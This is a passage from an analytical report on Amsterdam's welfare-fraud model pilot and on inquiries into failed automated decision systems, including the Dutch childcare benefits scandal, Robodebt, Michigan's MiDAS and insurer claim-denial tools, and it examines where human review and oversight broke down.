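The totals cover eight characteristics: gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They do not show what happened to people with a particular combination, such as non-Dutch mothers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off. Even a breakdown by combination would not have settled this, because the pilot was too small. Dividing 1,600 applicants by gender,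 citizenship, parenthood and whether they are under 30 gives 16 groups averaging 100 people, with perhaps ten people wrongly flagged in each.

The count of wrong flags also omits the effect of human review. An enforcement employee could dismiss a wrong flag before an investigation began, and the applicant would face little more than a delay. If the employee accepted nearly every flag, each wrong one could lead to requests for bank records or a home visit. To compare the burden on men and women, the city would need to count the unjustified investigations that took place. An employee influenced by the model might also record a wrong flag as correct, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

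### Disagreement over the lesson

One reading is that the checks worked, because the city tested its model before and during live use, found that it fell short and ended the pilot after a few months. The project cost about €500,000 by the city's rough estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Other Dutch systems had caused much greater harm. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

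On this reading, the live pilot and an official willing to act on it deserve more credit than the test before release, which the model passed. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, does not include all of the pilot's results. It marks the model as out of use but still lists its advantages, including that it judges applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

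De Zwart and the Participation Council believe the city should never have started the project. De Zwart objects to judging people by data about past behaviour. He also argues that a reweighted model might still treat smaller and smaller groups unfairly, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In early November 2023 he advised the city to end the project because its usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it.

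Much of this also applies to caseworkers, whose decisions can hide the same biases. The council agrees and considers the old process discriminatory too. Its proportionality argument is stronger because it applies whether a human or a model selects applications for investigation. If very few applications are fraudulent, even an unbiased method may subject too many honest people to investigation. But the 3% figure covers only fraud, while the model also looked for innocent mistakes that could leave applicants in debt, so the number of people screening might help is probably larger.

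Others think the city gave up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. A stricter threshold might have helped, because the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags had good grounds. If its scores ranked applications well, raising the threshold would have kept the strongest flags and could have outperformed the caseworkers with fewer investigations. But it would not reliably have removed the bias. Separate thresholds for each nationality might have, although the city would then have treated two people with the same score differently because of their nationality, which would be very hard to defend.

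After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. By spring 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

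Much of the disagreement concerns how certain the city needed to be. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not meet its condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". No statistical test can provide certainty, and the caseworkers could not have met the condition either. Amsterdam's audit office had urged the city's executive to discuss with the council how much certainty to seek in ruling out bias. The executive replied on 10 October 2023, after the pilot had ended, and agreed to hold this discussion in the first half of 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

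More data could have answered some of the questions. At the pilot's pace, another year would have added roughly 5,000 applications. If the gap between men and women in the invented example had persisted, it would have been about two and a half times its standard error, making it difficult to attribute to chance. But a live pilot of that length would also have exposed hundreds of people to wrong flags. The city could have avoided this by returning to its pre-pilot method, in which experts rechecked the model's flags and the flags had no effect on applicants.

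## Inquiries into failed automated decision systems

Amsterdam ended its pilot within months because the city kept testing the model while it was in use. In most of the cases below, the organisation kept using its system for years, and the public learned what had gone wrong from a data protection authority, a royal commission, auditors, journalists or the courts. These sources are not equally reliable, since a royal commission can demand documents and question officials under oath, while the complaint that opens a lawsuit contains one side's allegations.

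### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare benefit, which a department of the tax administration pays in advance and corrects later. From 2013 the department used a risk model to choose applications for a manual check before payment. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the model worked in its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

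The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each new application from 0 to 1 by comparing it with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery. Every month, software issued formal decisions on most applications, and the 100 with the highest scores went to staff, who could hold back the payment, phone the parents and ask for documents.

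Human reviewers therefore checked the selected applications and had the power to approve them. But they could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax administration confirmed that they did not know why the system had selected a case. If a high score came mainly from a long distance to the nursery, one phone call might have explained it. Without knowing the reason for the score, a reviewer had to search the whole file or keep asking for documents while the parents waited for their money.

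Reviewers also could not tell when nationality had contributed to a score. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to the department's director, not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not make it high without other indicators. The authority found the indicator in records from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. Nationality has some bearing on entitlement because foreign applicants must live in the country lawfully. However, the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it counted not being Dutch against people who were fully entitled to the benefit.

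The authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory because the department had no objective justification for treating the two groups differently. This conclusion did not depend on an error rate, and a good impact ratio would not have made the indicator lawful. The department dropped the indicator in 2018 only because it no longer helped to predict errors.

The authority might have found out sooner, but in July 2017 the tax administration told it that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks and that the administration held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. In April 2019 the department's director conceded that these statements were incorrect or incomplete.

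It is hard to say how much harm the model itself did. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the Dutch tax authorities mistakenly accused thousands of families of fraud. But many of the accusations came from separate investigations into organised fraud. In two of these, officials discriminated without using any score, by requesting details of all applicants with a particular nationality. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that November the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

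The tax administration also had other risk models. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025) refers to a study of one of them by the accounting firm KPMG. Based on that study, the responsible state secretary concluded that the use of the model had not met the privacy and security requirements of the time.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a human check that had worked fairly well. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services demanded repayments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages while on benefits. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview.

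For years before Robodebt, the department had compared benefit records with tax records, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year, officers took the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide exact pay details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could explain it. The system averaged the income reported by the employer over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and treated the average as the person's income in each fortnight.

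This fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims a benefit for the other half. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (these rates are invented).

```
actual income while on benefit:    0 per fortnight
averaged income:                   26,000 / 26 = 1,000 per fortnight
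supposed overpayment:              0.5 × (1,000 - 100) = 450 per fortnight
debt over 13 fortnights:           13 × 450 = 5,850
with the 10% penalty:              6,435
```

The department would demand A$6,435 from somebody who owed nothing.

The recipient could in theory correct the figure, but the department asked for details of wages from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect most debts to be based on averages. By 27 January 2017, this was the case for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

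Even people who responded to the letter could be assessed wrongly. It asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period, and many correctly confirmed their income for the year. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread that sum over every fortnight, even though their entitlement depended on what they earned in each one.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission as writing that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did". The scale of the scheme supports this, since from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. But the overview also describes a 2015 version of the scheme in which staff did the work by hand and still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not reply. An officer who applied the averaging rule correctly would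 have produced the same false debt as the software. Human sign-off would have changed little without the inquiry to the employer, which was the useful part of the old process.

### Checks outside the department

Australia's administrative tribunal rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in many cases. Each decision helped one person, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and report them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security, so that applicants and their lawyers could learn that others had already won.

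The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a better chance to stop the scheme because he investigated the whole system in early 2017. That April he found that it operated consistently with the law. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials gave the Ombudsman this advice only when he pressed for it, and they gave him an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied.

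*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015, during the preparation of the proposal that went to a cabinet committee. Both findings were of serious corrupt conduct. The commission cleared the four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and it referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial. The Ombudsman was independent and was asking the right question. He needed the original documents, including the instructions on which the lawyers had based their advice, and more staff would not necessarily have helped.

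The scheme ended in November 2019, soon after the government's chief legal adviser concluded that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. Beach (2026), in the 23 June Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

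The government has accepted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. The parties settled the claim that officials knew this, or did not care, so it never went to trial. The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from 2021. It also covers some people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death.

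Beach cites a projection that the last individually assessed claims will be paid by the end of July 2028, so someone who received a false debt in late 2016 might wait more than eleven years. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered. The average payment would then be roughly A$3,500, after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation.

### Unemployment benefits in Michigan

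Michigan had made much the same mistake two years earlier. Its unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, accused people of fraud partly by spreading their wages evenly over a three-month period. A man who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for seven would appear to have earned wages in all thirteen. Government Technology reports that the system decided many of these cases without staff involvement from October 2013 to August 2015.

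The reported error rates for Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system cover different sets of cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's first review, which covered some of the automated cases, found 93% of them wrong. The state then reviewed all the cases that had not been appealed. The agency, by then part of TIA-UI, reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, or about 34,000.

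Other cases had gone from the computer to an employee. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports an interim result for 14,454 of these cases.

| Fraud findings | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Appealed | 92% |
| First batch reviewed by the state | 93% |
| Made by the computer alone, not appealed | 85% |
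| Made with some human involvement (interim) | 47.5% |

The last two rows suggest that staff caught some errors. They don't show how many, because cases weren't randomly assigned to staff, and the ones that an employee saw may have been stronger to begin with. An error rate of nearly half is still very high for an accusation of fraud. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over the quarter. Even a careful employee who compared a claim with the averaged wages would have confirmed the accusation.

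A reversal does not prove that the person was innocent, so the percentages do not show how many claimants were honest. After the federal labour department disallowed the averaging, the agency reversed such cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often did not do. Some of the people whose cases were reversed may have worked while claiming. The more important failure, however, was that the agency had called them fraudsters without the evidence to prove it.

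Appeals did little to correct this at the time. In April 2016 the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations against them, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the agency had to better explain why it was accusing them. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Appeals resolved only 4,955, or 7%, of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period.

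The fraud cases in the full review involved 49,910 people, and some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and assigned them to trained staff. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

Fully checking even ten random cases could have exposed the problem within weeks, but the reviewers would have needed weekly wage figures from the employers, because checking against the wages in the computer would have found nothing.

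### Two American health insurers

The evidence on American insurers is weaker because it comes mainly from journalists and lawsuits. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the treatment on a claim with a list of accepted diagnoses. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

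At that rate, doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about seventy doctors working full time for the two months. A company that plans for 100 hours cannot be expecting anyone to read the files, and a manager could have seen this from the staffing plan alone.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process covered mostly inexpensive tests and procedures and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. Patients sued in California that July. ProPublica's figures, if correct, show that the claims received little review, but they don't show how many denials were wrong, since many of the claims may not have met the insurer's rules.

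In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool from one of its subsidiaries that estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice, and disciplined employees who deviated from the estimates. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care.

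In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The remaining claims rest partly on company documents that told members that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true.

The lawsuit's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is also an allegation, and it is misleading. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs themselves say that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Any number of the other 99,800 denials could have been wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. In Michigan, the error rate among appealed findings was close to the rate among the computer's other findings, but only a full review could show that. UnitedHealth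 could narrow the range considerably by having independent doctors review a few hundred unappealed denials.

### Rotterdam's missing test

Rotterdam says it never ran the kind of fairness test that Amsterdam did. The consulting firm Accenture built the city's model to estimate which welfare recipients might be committing fraud. According to van Schie and colleagues, the model learned from known fraud cases using 315 variables, including enrolment in a language course, neighbourhood, and several facts about motherhood, household composition and past partners.

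Journalists from Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested it on anonymised data. Non-Dutch mothers with money problems had one of the highest-risk profiles, and they scored even higher if they were young and spoke little Dutch. A high score does not by itself mean that someone was wrongly investigated, so these tests do not measure how many people the city wrongly investigated.

van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found the bias before it used the model, by examining the list of variables against the history of Dutch welfare policy. Such a reading costs little and requires no sensitive data about individuals. It can raise a well-founded suspicion about a variable like language courses. With 315 variables that interact, it cannot establish how large the effect is, or whether another variable cancels it out, so the city would still have needed the test.

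The chapter's table lists the model as in service from 2018 to 2021, but its abstract says that Rotterdam discontinued it in 2023, after the journalists' report. If the table is right, the city had stopped using the model before the report came out, so the report can be credited with explaining the model's bias but not with ending its use.

### Sorting the failures

Most of these systems failed in more than one way. The table groups the failures by what was wrong with the check, and the last column gives a test the organisation or its overseer could have run.

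| Failure | Examples | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Michigan's computer-only findings; fairness in Rotterdam | Examine a random sample in full and compare groups |
| Too little time or information | Dutch reviewers who did not know the reason for a flag; Cigna's doctors (reported) | Divide the staff's hours by the number of cases; ask reviewers why a case was flagged |
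| No authority to change the outcome | The Australian tribunal, which could cancel a debt but not stop the averaging; UnitedHealth's employees (alleged) | Look at what happens to the rule, and to the employee, after an override |
| Wrong quantity | Annual income in Australia; quarterly wages in Michigan | Compare the figure under review with the one in the law |
| Appeal too late | Michigan's notices and its queue of 26,000 appeals | Count the days between the loss of money and a ruling |
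| False answers to the overseer | The Australian Ombudsman in 2017 | Obtain the original documents |

These failures need different remedies. More reviewers would help where nobody checks decisions or reviewers have too little time. They would not have helped the Australian recipients who confirmed their annual income, or a Michigan claimant whose file contained only quarterly wages. A rule that a qualified person must approve every denial resembles many of the policies that Ben Green criticises, and a doctor could comply with it by signing fifty denials at once.

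A better model would not have solved most of these problems either. Robodebt calculated average income by division, without making any predictions, and its arithmetic was correct. A confidence threshold would probably have let every case through, because the calculation involved no uncertainty. The main issue was whether the average was evidence of a debt, a question that lawyers for the department's sister ministry had answered before the scheme began.

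### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

Inquiries start after a scandal, so they are weak evidence of how often such systems fail. Van Schie and colleagues list eight Dutch government systems that they consider discriminatory, but the list does not include the systems that worked, so readers cannot tell whether eight is a large or small share of the total. Some failures are missing too. A model that delays a small payment to many people by two weeks may never attract a journalist or a lawyer, although it could do more total harm than a system that ruins a few people.

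The cases also rarely include a fair comparison with the process the software replaced. The Royal Commission's account makes the older Australian procedure look much better than Robodebt, but it does not give the older procedure's error rate. Amsterdam was the only city among these cases that tested its caseworkers, and it found that they were biased too.

When several checks fail together, an inquiry can seldom show which one would have prevented the failure if it had worked. If the Dutch reviewers had known the reasons for each flag, they might have objected to the use of nationality or accepted it, as their colleagues in the fraud investigations did. Experiments that change one thing at a time provide better evidence.

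Inquiries are also slow. The anti-corruption findings on Robodebt came eleven years after the proposal reached the cabinet, and none of the systems described here was a language model. A regulator that wanted a failure rate sooner would have to examine systems chosen at random from a complete register, including those nobody has complained about.
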